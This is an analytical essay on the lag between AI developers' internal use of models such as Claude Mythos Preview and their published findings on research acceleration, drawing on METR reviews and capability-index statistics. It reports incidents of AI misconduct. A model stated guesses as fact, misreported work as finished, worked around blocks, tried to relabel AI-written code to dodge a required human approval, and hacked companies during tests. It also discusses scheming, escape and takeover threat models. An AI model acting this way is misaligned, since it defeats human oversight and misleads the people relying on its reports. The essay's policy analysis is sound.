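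Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes, from several snapshots, to give some idea of what the officer saw. In one, an employee asked for a tutorial on computer chips and found four factual errors in it, despite having twice asked the model to check its facts. In another, the model finished optimising a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code. Its notes show that it was trying to get a lucky measurement it could record as a new best. A competent researcher wouldn't do this, but the examples don't show how often the model did.

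Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought that the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four others gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so this time. Two months earlier, Anthropic had relied on a survey even more. METR noted that the February Risk Report's conclusion about Opus 4.6 was based primarily on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the autonomy tests had become too easy for that model.

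In a second survey, technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Their answers varied widely and averaged about 4×. Anthropic calculated that this gain would less than double the pace of overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace through productivity alone would require a gain of about 40×.

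Those figures imply a rough speed-up factor, although Anthropic did not publish one. Suppose progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' productivity. If a 40× gain doubles the rate of progress, the power is about 0.19 (40^0.19 ≈ 2). A 4× gain then gives a speed-up factor of about 1.3. This is well below 2, but the calculation depends on staff guessing their own productivity accurately and on Anthropic's estimate of how much productivity affects progress. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was probably right about the threshold, but he was less sure than he would have liked and found it odd that the company showed so little concern at 4×.

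The last piece of evidence is the best argument for not rushing a finding. In the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that the model had independently made major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up each claim, the contribution turned out to be real but smaller than it had first appeared, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an idea that a person had already specified. A finding based on the first week might therefore have overstated the model's abilities. (Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it might have missed contributions that nobody noticed.)

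Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". It acknowledged that the model might accelerate research through narrow strengths without being able to replace most researchers. It thought this unlikely, reasoning that a narrow ability would have to be extreme to have that effect, and that staff would notice an ability that extreme.

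That reasoning seems sound, but it relies on staff having the model. The finding described weeks of research that had already happened, so it could not have been a condition for starting that research. Anthropic did not need all of that research to reach the finding, though, because it could survey 18 people and examine their failed tasks without giving the model to everybody else. Wider access mattered more for finding rare failures and for checking how large contributions looked after several weeks.

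### Should the February Risk Report have covered it?

Anthropic published its first Risk Report on the day staff started using Mythos Preview. The most capable model the report covered was Opus 4.6. Readers noticed the coincidence in April, when the system card gave the date of internal use, and some argued that the report should have included Mythos Preview.

Under version 3.0 of the policy, a Risk Report had to cover an internal model once Anthropic determined that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic had already seen enough while training Mythos Preview to hold its first review before internal use, so it knew that the model was unusual. It later described the model as significantly more capable than Opus 4.6 and judged the risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

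The rule applied only after a determination, and Anthropic may not have made one by 24 February. It's unclear whether staff got the model before or after the report came out that day. Anthropic could have kept the model out of the report by waiting until the 25th, so the shared date is weak evidence that it chose the date to avoid reporting the model. On a literal reading, Anthropic probably complied. But the rule then oddly required Anthropic to report less if it knew less about a model's risks when staff started using it.

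The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* questions whether Anthropic met its 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of an internal model. If Anthropic had determined on 24 February that Mythos Preview was in scope, its analysis would have been due on 25 March. Anthropic published on 7 April, which met the deadline only if it made that determination at least about 12 days into internal use, or never made it. The post calls a breach unclear, partly because the policy did not explain what counts as a "significant" risk, and complains that Anthropic never plainly stated whether the model was in scope.

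The author thought the second complaint was stronger. Anthropic also had to publish an analysis when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, and some outside companies had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April. If the limited release in April counted as a public deployment, it is hard to see why the earlier access did not. One commenter replied that "public" naturally means available to ordinary people, who couldn't get the model in either case. Others pointed out that Anthropic itself had cited the public deployment rule in the system card.

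Anthropic does not appear to have replied in the comments, but it had already changed part of the wording on 2 April. Version 3.0 compared an internal model with public models, while version 3.1 compares it with the models in a previous Risk Report. The change did not settle when Anthropic has to decide whether a model is in scope. The author wanted that decision to come before internal use.

The 30-day complaint had modest practical stakes. On the strictest reading, the public would have got an analysis 13 days earlier, but staff would still have had the model for a month by then. The complaint also rests on misalignment risk, and Anthropic maintained that Mythos Preview had not greatly changed its assessment of automated research, so an earlier publication might have contained much the same finding.

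The August Risk Report covered models that Anthropic had not released. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company had disclosed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic intended this model for internal use only and described it as a noticeable improvement for that purpose. So the public can learn about a model that is never sold, though in this case people had to wait for a scheduled report.

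### Later Claude models

Anthropic's promise to repeat its review concerned alignment. Its findings on research capability have continued to depend on internal use.

Claude Mythos 5 was released to partners on 9 June. Anthropic's most significant reason for concluding that the model had not crossed the threshold was again extensive use before release. The evidence was more systematic this time, with examples drawn from a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version. In 41 of them, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16, it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't, and in nine it worked around a block instead of stopping. In one of those nine, a code change needed two human approvals because an AI agent had written it. The model tried to relabel the change as a person's work so that it would need only one, but a permission check stopped it.

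In the June card, Anthropic could also check the April finding against a later model for the first time. If Mythos Preview had started a cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next, Mythos 5 should have risen even further above the old trend. It scored 161.3 on the capability index, compared with 158.9 for the best Mythos Preview snapshot, and was about as far above the trend as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic took this as evidence of a single jump followed by normal progress. The evidence is reassuring but not strong, because the uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap and the cards are only two months apart. It also came 15 weeks after staff started using Mythos Preview.

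METR tested a Mythos 5 snapshot on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information from Anthropic to judge this more confidently. An outside evaluator would therefore have struggled to clear Mythos 5 through testing alone, before or after internal use.

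Mythos 5 also came with a new restriction on AI research that applied only to customers. In Claude Fable 5, the general-use version, Anthropic added classifiers that detect requests for help with frontier model development, such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips. In Anthropic's apps, a less capable model then handles the request. The company said it worried about accelerating other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Meanwhile, its own staff were using the model for research and engineering. Anthropic's reasoning is coherent if its safeguards are better than its rivals', but it means the acceleration inside Anthropic is judged only afterwards.

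Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was speeding up internal research in line with existing trends and that the risk from automated research remained low. However, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests. In November, Anthropic described its finding that Mythos 5.2 had not met the research threshold as uncertain, and a day later it declared the threshold met.

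### Checks at other companies, and missing safeguards

OpenAI learned about its internal model for very long autonomous tasks in a similar way, through limited, monitored use. This approach is better suited than Anthropic's 24-hour review to detecting behaviour that takes a long time to appear, but like that review, it is a check on behaviour.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a safety case before some large-scale internal deployments, depending on the model's research capability. That rule is for future models, while Anthropic has published the results of a check it carried out.

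Two researchers at GovAI, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, argue that developers do too little before using their models internally. At a briefing on 29 September, Chan said models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, *We can't trust them completely*, 2 October 2026). He thought this was potentially a factor in some of the year's incidents, though he didn't name one, and suggested that companies' published tests might not represent how they use their models.

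OpenAI's safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during a test in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Claude models also hacked three companies while running without the safety monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on its public versions.

But these were cybersecurity tests, where developers deliberately switch off some protections to see what a model can do. Anthropic describes this as standard for such tests and blames the incidents on a misconfiguration that connected the models to the internet when they should have been isolated. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic accepted that its operational security had failed and also blamed the models' willingness to take harmful actions. The incidents are good evidence that unreleased or unprotected models can do damage,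 but weaker evidence about the safeguards in place when staff use a model for ordinary research.

Anthropic monitored most internal traffic during the pilot use of Mythos 5 and found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Monitoring was done on transcripts after the event, so it could find bad behaviour but not necessarily prevent it. It also did not cover everything. Among the problems in the August Risk Report, Mowshowitz lists a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

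Chan's point about unrepresentative tests best fits the Mythos Preview case, where weeks of real work revealed behaviour that a day of testing had missed. Better internal safeguards would help with that problem by catching or blocking harmful actions, but they would do much less about research acceleration. A model that speeds up its developer's research is doing what the developer wants, and monitors for misbehaviour aren't designed to flag that.

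## How far internal models run ahead of public findings

For Claude Mythos Preview, 42 days passed between first staff use and a published finding. It's hard to say whether that is typical, because developers rarely publish the date when staff first got access to a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a chart of the code its staff contribute, which marks model launches since Claude 1. The chart marks Mythos Preview twice, for internal access and for release, but marks Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, only once each.

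Three of Anthropic's 2026 models have at least an approximate starting date. "Model 2" and "Model 4" are placeholder names for models that Anthropic had not released when outsiders learned of them.

| Model | When staff had it | Public release | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | 7 April, to selected partners | 42 days |
| Model 2 | By 15 July | None planned | No end date |
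| Model 4 | Late September | None under that name | Unknown |

The best-known figures for OpenAI's lag, about seven months for GPT-4 and ten for o1, are for models from before 2025. The GPT-4 figure also starts at the end of pretraining, which isn't necessarily when staff began using the model for work. OpenAI's staff clearly had Astra before its customers did, but nobody outside the company can calculate the lag without a start date.

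This is too little evidence to support an average lead in days. A lead in days is also hard to interpret, because a month's head start means a larger capability gap when models are improving quickly. The capability gap itself is more informative, and a rough public measurement of it now exists for Anthropic.

### METR's chart and the index behind it

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, includes a chart that plots Anthropic's public models and internal snapshots on the same axes. The internal dates mark when staff gained general access, not when the snapshots were first used, so if anything the chart understates the internal lead.

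The vertical axis is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed. The method estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to ability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The $C_m$ values, put on a convenient scale, are the index. Two models don't need to have taken the same tests, because the estimated difficulties link them.

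Under the formula, a model whose ability is far above a benchmark's difficulty scores close to 100% whatever its exact ability, so the result hardly helps to estimate that ability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes, citing METR's assessment, that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way. The ability estimates for the newest internal models are therefore likely to be the least reliable, and the size of the gap depends on them.

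The scores also come from Anthropic. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models and worked from the company's records and interviews with staff. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, raised the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its index scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones. This worry is reasonable when comparing Anthropic with other developers, but it matters less for the gap between two Anthropic models, since the same inflation would probably affect both.

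### What a lead of five points means

Brinton used METR's chart to estimate the average lead at about 5 AECI points. The estimate averages the daily gap between internal and publicly available capability from late February, when staff had an early Mythos Preview, to late September, when they had Model 4. It rises to 5.4 after accounting for the period of Fable's rollback, and the lowest variant gives 4.5. These are back-of-the-envelope numbers from a short post, but they don't vary much.

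Five points is about twice the distance between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, whose scores in Anthropic's June system card were 2.4 points apart.

An older pair of models may be easier to picture. On Epoch AI's public index, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130.0 and the upgraded version of October 2024 scores 134.3, according to Epoch AI. That is a gap of 4.3 points, and the two models came out four months apart. By this comparison, someone using the best public Claude model in the summer of 2026 was, on average, a little further behind Anthropic's staff than a user of the June Sonnet was behind a user of the October one. (The comparison is loose. The two indices use different benchmark results, and a point near 160 needn't mean the same in practice as a point near 130.)

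In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads the recent trend in METR's chart as about 29 points a year. At that rate, a 5-point lead is about nine weeks of progress. METR put the recent rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, which implies roughly 15 points a year before October 2025. At the earlier rate, 5 points would have taken four months.

Patel points out the reverse of this calculation, that the same delay covers a larger gap in capability as progress speeds up. Mythos Preview's 42-day delay would have amounted to about 1.8 points at the earlier rate of progress, but amounts to about 3.3 at the recent rate. The public could therefore fall further behind even if a developer kept its release lag constant or shortened it somewhat.

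The lead also varied a lot around the average. Model 2 and another internal snapshot, Model 3 Early, have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which dprkay equates with three weeks of progress. dprkay guesses that each pair is two snapshots of the same pretrained model. If those public models were the best available at the time, the lead on those dates was about a third of Brinton's average, and it must have been well above 5 points on other dates.

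Brinton's figure compares models with other models. The public can also know about a model it can't use, because a Risk Report may cover one that nobody outside Anthropic has access to. But the public's knowledge can be out of date if the report covers models that staff have already replaced. Both were true of Anthropic's August report.

### One finding, from July to November

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its most capable models were in extensive internal use for research and engineering, and that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases. Anthropic concluded that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and rated the risk from automated R&D as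 low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the security content of the 186-page report, found "noticeably less conviction" behind that rating and noted that the company's best task-based tests had saturated.

The factor of two matters because one of the two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of progress driven substantially by AI. METR calls the threshold an early warning. It is early because a company could double its pace while people still direct the research, and well before its models could cause a catastrophe on their own.

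METR received a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less sure than in the public one, as Brinsa describes. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

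METR seems right about this. A year at 1.97 times the normal rate contains about 719 days of normal progress, and a year at double the rate contains 730, an eleven-day difference that no measurement in this field can detect. Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, because it matched the company's best guess, and the company's private view that the estimate was probably too high counts in its favour. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe a company working at 1.3 times the normal rate or at 1.97 times, and readers need to know which to judge how much time is left before the threshold.

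The dates show how long it took for the rest to come out:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Coverage date of the Risk Report |
| 12 August | METR's staff begin work at Anthropic |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the Risk Report |
| Late September | Most Anthropic staff have Model 4 |
| 29 October | METR finishes its work at Anthropic |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the report and its own assessment |
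| 10 November | Anthropic declares the threshold met |

METR judged that catastrophic risk from the July models was low and that they had plausibly crossed the threshold. These judgements are consistent, given the threshold's purpose. But the review came late, 83 days after the report and 113 days after the coverage date. If Anthropic's models kept improving at 29 points a year, the best internal model gained about 9 points in those 113 days, nearly twice the average lead that Brinton calculated. By the time the public learned that the July models might have crossed the threshold, Anthropic's staff had been using Model 4 for more than a month.

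Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic gave another public estimate in between, putting the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before. That is consistent with a private estimate of just under two in August, but it would have left most readers thinking the threshold was further off. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but went further than its review. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

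### What METR could not publish

METR's long stay at Anthropic gave it better evidence, but it could show less of it. Its staff did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether METR's findings depended on it.

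METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for reaching them. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

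The redacted forecasts are the most important omission for judging timing. Benchmark trends describe models that already exist, while a forecast of the next model's abilities, or an estimate of how quickly algorithms are improving, might reveal an acceleration before it appears in finished models. If so, the evidence Anthropic published would show an acceleration later than the evidence it withheld. A detailed account of how one company sped up its research could help others do the same, which explains the redactions, but they still make the conclusions harder to check.

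METR reviewed another part of the August report with less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions. Even this lighter review came out 67 days after the report, on 20 October, which was 16 days before the review of the automated R&D section. Without the deeper access it had for the R&D review, METR would have had much less evidence for judging Anthropic's speed-up.

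### The February report, reviewed in May

METR's first review of this kind was more obviously out of date. It was published on 8 May, 73 days after the February Risk Report it reviewed, which covered models only up to Claude Opus 4.6. Staff had been using Mythos Preview throughout those 73 days, and by then its system card had been public for a month.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating R&D was very low, but did not think Anthropic had shown this. The staff survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also knew from its own research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. From the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

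It changed its mind because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR had run its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating any important field of research. Relying on such evidence was sensible in May, but the evidence didn't exist in February, when the company had to decide what its staff could do with the model. This approach can never work for a model that stays inside the company, because the public has no chance to notice what it can do.

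According to METR's updated review, Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including its internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR recommended that Anthropic report other kinds of evidence that would serve as leading indicators. By August Anthropic had at least one such indicator, the one that implied 1.97, but METR had to work out that figure from the private version.

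An outside review can take less than ten weeks, and METR could presumably have finished either of its reviews sooner with more staff or less ambitious goals. The next problem is harder to fix with more resources because it comes from the kind of quantity Anthropic chose for its threshold.

### Why a change of pace is slow to detect

A developer can find out in an afternoon whether a model passes an exam. Testing whether the rate of progress has doubled takes longer, because it requires several models from before the change to establish the old rate and several from after it to establish the new one.

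Suppose the old rate of improvement is $r$ points a year and the new rate is $s$ times as fast. After $t$ years at the new rate, a new model will score about $(s-1)rt$ points above the old trend. With $r = 15$ and $s = 1.9$, this gap grows by a little over one point a month. Individual scores are much less precise than that. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a range of 129.9 to 138.7, or about 4.4 points either side of its estimate. The acceleration would take about four months to move a new model that far above the old trend.

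Estimating a new slope takes several models, because a single model above the trend could be a one-off. If models arrive at a steady pace and their scores have similar, independent errors, the uncertainty in the slope shrinks in proportion to $T^{-3/2}$, where $T$ is the length of the period. A longer period both adds models and spreads them further apart. Three months of data therefore leave the slope about eight times as uncertain as a full year does.

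METR compared about a year of Anthropic's scores, beginning in October 2025, with those from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated that the newer scores were rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is good evidence that Anthropic had sped up, but it doesn't settle whether the company had doubled its pace, since 2 is well inside the interval. Six months earlier, around the time of the Mythos Preview system card, the interval would have been nearly three times as wide by the rule above, which is wide enough to include no acceleration.

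That interval is also too narrow because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include in the trend. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Drawing also on the evidence it couldn't publish, METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

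Epoch AI's analysis of the whole industry was similarly slow to identify a change. It compared two years of data with the previous two and found that the best score on its index had started rising 90% faster in April 2024. The data included a model from November 2025, 19 months after the change. METR's estimate of the length of tasks AI can complete, which measures roughly the same thing, showed a 40% acceleration dated to October 2024. Even in hindsight, the two measures differed by six months on the date of the acceleration and by a factor of two on its size.

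### A jump or a new trend

Anthropic's data could be read in opposite ways a few months apart. In June, Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview and saw a single jump followed by normal progress. A jump was plausible because Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new tier of models, larger than the Opus models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that progress might slow again once the company's use of computing power returned to its trend.

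By November the newer internal models had made a lasting change look more plausible. Mowshowitz argues that someone who sees only the public models can still argue for a single jump at Mythos, but that the internal models rule it out. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. "Rule out" may be too strong, because dprkay redrew the chart several ways and found that a jump combined with a smaller change of slope, to 1.63 times the rate before Mythos, also matched the data quite well. Still, the most useful evidence for distinguishing the two explanations came from models that the public couldn't use and, in some cases, hadn't heard of.

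A chart that dates recent models by internal access and older ones by public release will show some acceleration even if there was none, because only the recent models shift to earlier dates. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Partly for that reason, Epoch AI used four ways of selecting data points when it studied whether AI capabilities have accelerated, and fitted eight possible trends to each selection. Its main conclusions held across all four selections, but this is a lot of checking for a quantity that a company might want to act on within weeks.

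### Working out the cause takes longer still

A clear change of slope wouldn't be enough to meet Anthropic's threshold, which also requires that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the change. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may instead be a delayed version of the speed-up that came with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The industry's acceleration in 2024 was mostly OpenAI's and coincided with these models. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year but showed one of about the same size in late 2025, so each company's rate of improvement doubled once, at different times.

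If that is right, coding agents had little to do with it. METR partly agreed. It judged that factors other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025, and that a slow stretch at Anthropic before then could make the later increase look bigger. But it thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. The 80% is a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and much of the evidence for it is redacted. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure.

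An aggregate can accelerate even when none of its parts do. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a spring 2026 analysis of a few months of data, gives revenue as an example. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8× in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at 3–4× a year and Anthropic at about 10×. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, the overall rate moved towards 10×, which could be mistaken for every company speeding up if only the total were visible.

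Anthropic avoided some of this delay by basing its 10 November finding partly on what it expected from future models. A finding based only on the benchmark trend would take much longer. METR's interval extends 0.4 below its estimate. If the true figure is 2.2, that margin would have to shrink to 0.2 to exclude figures below 2. By the rule above, and ignoring any error in the old rate, this would take about 19 months of data after the change instead of 12. The change dates from October 2025, so Anthropic would not have enough data until about May 2027.

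## Does acceleration happen before the report?

A developer that needs a year or more of data to confirm that its pace has doubled will confirm it after much of the extra research is done. Some critics think the problem goes deeper than slow statistics. In their view, a finding that arrives around release would come too late even if the tests were perfect. Put together, their argument runs like this:

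1. Research speeds up when a developer uses a model internally, not when it releases the model.
2. Internal use begins before the finding.
3. The developer can't take back the results of that use, such as better methods or a successor already in training.
4. The precautions that a finding triggers therefore arrive too late.

The first two steps are mostly right about what developers do now. The third groups things a developer can undo with things it can't, and whether the fourth is right depends on what the developer must do after a finding.

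### Who makes the argument

The critics are concerned about different harms. In the January 2025 essay that likened release testing to crash tests, METR listed three dangers that exist before release: someone could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue its own goals while staff are using it. METR wanted developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It still considered testing before release necessary. Acceleration wasn't among the three dangers, but METR did argue that a model able to automate AI research needs strong security long before release.

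Acceleration is more central to the April 2025 primer from Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In it, Stix and colleagues describe a loop in which a developer uses a model to automate part of its research, the research produces a better model, and the better model takes over the work. With each turn of the loop, people find it harder to follow what is happening. In their worst case, the model working on its own successor is "scheming", meaning that it covertly pursues its own goals. They also compared AI with industries that handle dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides, and found that the rules there cover handling inside the laboratory even if the product never goes on sale.

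The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, applies the argument to models' goals. *Beware delaying public deployment*, published about four months after Anthropic's staff got Claude Mythos Preview, assumes that an AI takeover would happen only after a public release, but argues that the model that takes over would still get its goals from the model that did the research to build it. By the time anyone tests the dangerous model for release, it might be able to fake good behaviour, escape, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. It would also be extremely useful, which would create strong pressure to release it. In the group's scenario *AI 2027*, one model fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. Company and government leaders are deferring to the successor by December, but humanity doesn't die until 2030. The scenario is fiction, so it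 illustrates the argument but doesn't show that events would go this way.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive and a co-author of the primer, puts the critical date earliest. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quoted Hobbhahn in July 2026, a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Hobbhahn expects a smart misaligned model to do damage during training or internal tests. If so, even a test before internal use could come too late. This claim about harmful behaviour supports earlier testing, but it is little evidence about acceleration, because a model that staff are only testing isn't yet speeding up anyone's research.

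### Internal use speeds up one company, release speeds up the rest

The first step of the argument is true of research inside the developer. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that current decisions about internal use determine what future public models can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes a similar view of misalignment, though not of acceleration. It claims that catastrophic harm from external use is unlikely compared with harm from internal use.

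The best objection to the claim that acceleration happens before the report is that release also speeds up research at other companies, which can use the released model in their own research or train their models on its outputs. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes this and calls it plausibly the biggest downside of public release. A check at release therefore comes before part of the acceleration, and that part could be large for the industry as a whole. Anthropic restricts AI research requests in Claude Fable 5 for this reason. The objection narrows the claim but doesn't refute it, because nothing that happens at release affects the research the developer has already done.

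The AI Futures Project also concludes that holding back a release can make matters worse, because the public falls further behind if the company keeps developing and using models in the meantime. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year on Anthropic's capability index, each month of delay adds about 2.4 points to the gap, the same as the difference between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The group argues that this gives society less time to understand and react, concentrates power in fewer hands, and leaves outside safety researchers studying weaker models. It recommends against delaying a public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use, and tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. Its other examples are the US government's export controls on Claude Fable and its restriction on GPT-5.6.

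This argument is weaker for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The group accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term and finds the medium-term effect unclear. But it also identifies a problem with findings at release. When a finding is bad, the obvious response is to withhold the model from customers, which does not affect the developer's own research. Anthropic's pause on general releases, announced on 30 November, would widen the gap if its internal research continued at full speed.

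### Use before the finding is a practice, not a law of nature

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company published its finding on the model's AI research capability. But a developer bases decisions about its own research on what it knows privately, and it may know a finding before publishing it. The finding lag, the time between staff getting the model and the company reaching its finding, was therefore at most 42 days.

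A developer could also reverse the order. Google DeepMind, for example, has a rule on safety cases before large-scale internal use, and the second step would be false wherever the company applied it. Defenders of the usual order have a few reasons for keeping it.

Early snapshots must often be weaker than the final model, but the difference can be small. Anthropic ran its slowest biology tests for Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot because they took too long to run on the final one, and it was confident that the two had comparable abilities in the areas that mattered for risk. If an early snapshot is close enough to the final model for a bioweapons assessment, it may well be able to speed up research.

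Testing late can also make the findings more accurate, because the versions a developer might release are closer to the product than a rough draft is. In the Mythos Preview card, the company admitted that late in its evaluations it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities. An earlier finding could therefore have understated those abilities, which is the more dangerous error.

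Still, this is a reason to add a second finding, not to skip the first. A developer could give a provisional conclusion about the snapshot its staff are about to receive and revise it later. annawang (2026) notes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that a testing period could start from the first snapshot, the final one, or any that is sufficiently similar to the one staff will use. A finding could be tied to any of the same snapshots. Testing late also has less of an advantage when there is no time to do it properly. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, often through a single usage-limited connection shared with other testers.

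The most convincing reason to think acceleration happens before the report is that some of the best evidence, such as staff surveys, can be collected only once staff are using the model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that carefully questioning well-informed staff is one of the best ways to estimate the speed-up, especially for a model the public can't use.

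The second step still holds under this reply, because if the evidence comes from use, some use has to come first. The reply refutes the assumption that a developer could have reached an equally good finding on the first day. But it doesn't justify giving the model to the entire company, and the number of people with access greatly affects how much research happens before the finding.

### What six weeks are worth

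Suppose staff use a model for $L$ days before the report, and research runs at $s$ times the pace it would have without AI. The company then makes $sL$ days' worth of normal progress in $L$ days, so the extra progress is

$$(s-1)L$$

For the 42 days of Mythos Preview, three illustrative speed-up factors give:

| Speed-up factor | Normal progress made in 42 days | Extra progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 54.6 days | 12.6 days |
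| 2 | 84 days | 42 days |
| 3 | 126 days | 84 days |

Which row is closest to the truth depends on how productivity turns into progress. Anthropic's technical staff put their own productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about 4×, and the company's view of what such a gain is worth implies a speed-up factor of about 1.3. Redwood Research uses a different model. It assumes that research output grows as the speed of staff to the power 0.55, with computing power for experiments held fixed. It also assumes that research drives two-thirds of AI progress, while larger training runs account for the other third. If AI really made everyone four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, the factor would be

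$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 4^{0.55}+\tfrac{1}{3}\approx 1.75$$

Redwood Research doubted the 4× figure. Its best guess was that AI made staff about 1.55 times as fast, which gives a speed-up factor of about 1.2. On these estimates, the extra progress before the Mythos Preview finding was between 8 and 32 days.

The exponent is also a guess. Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and if staff work 4× as fast, these give factors of about 1.3 and 2.1. The same staff survey answer can therefore put a model well below Anthropic's factor of two or just above it.

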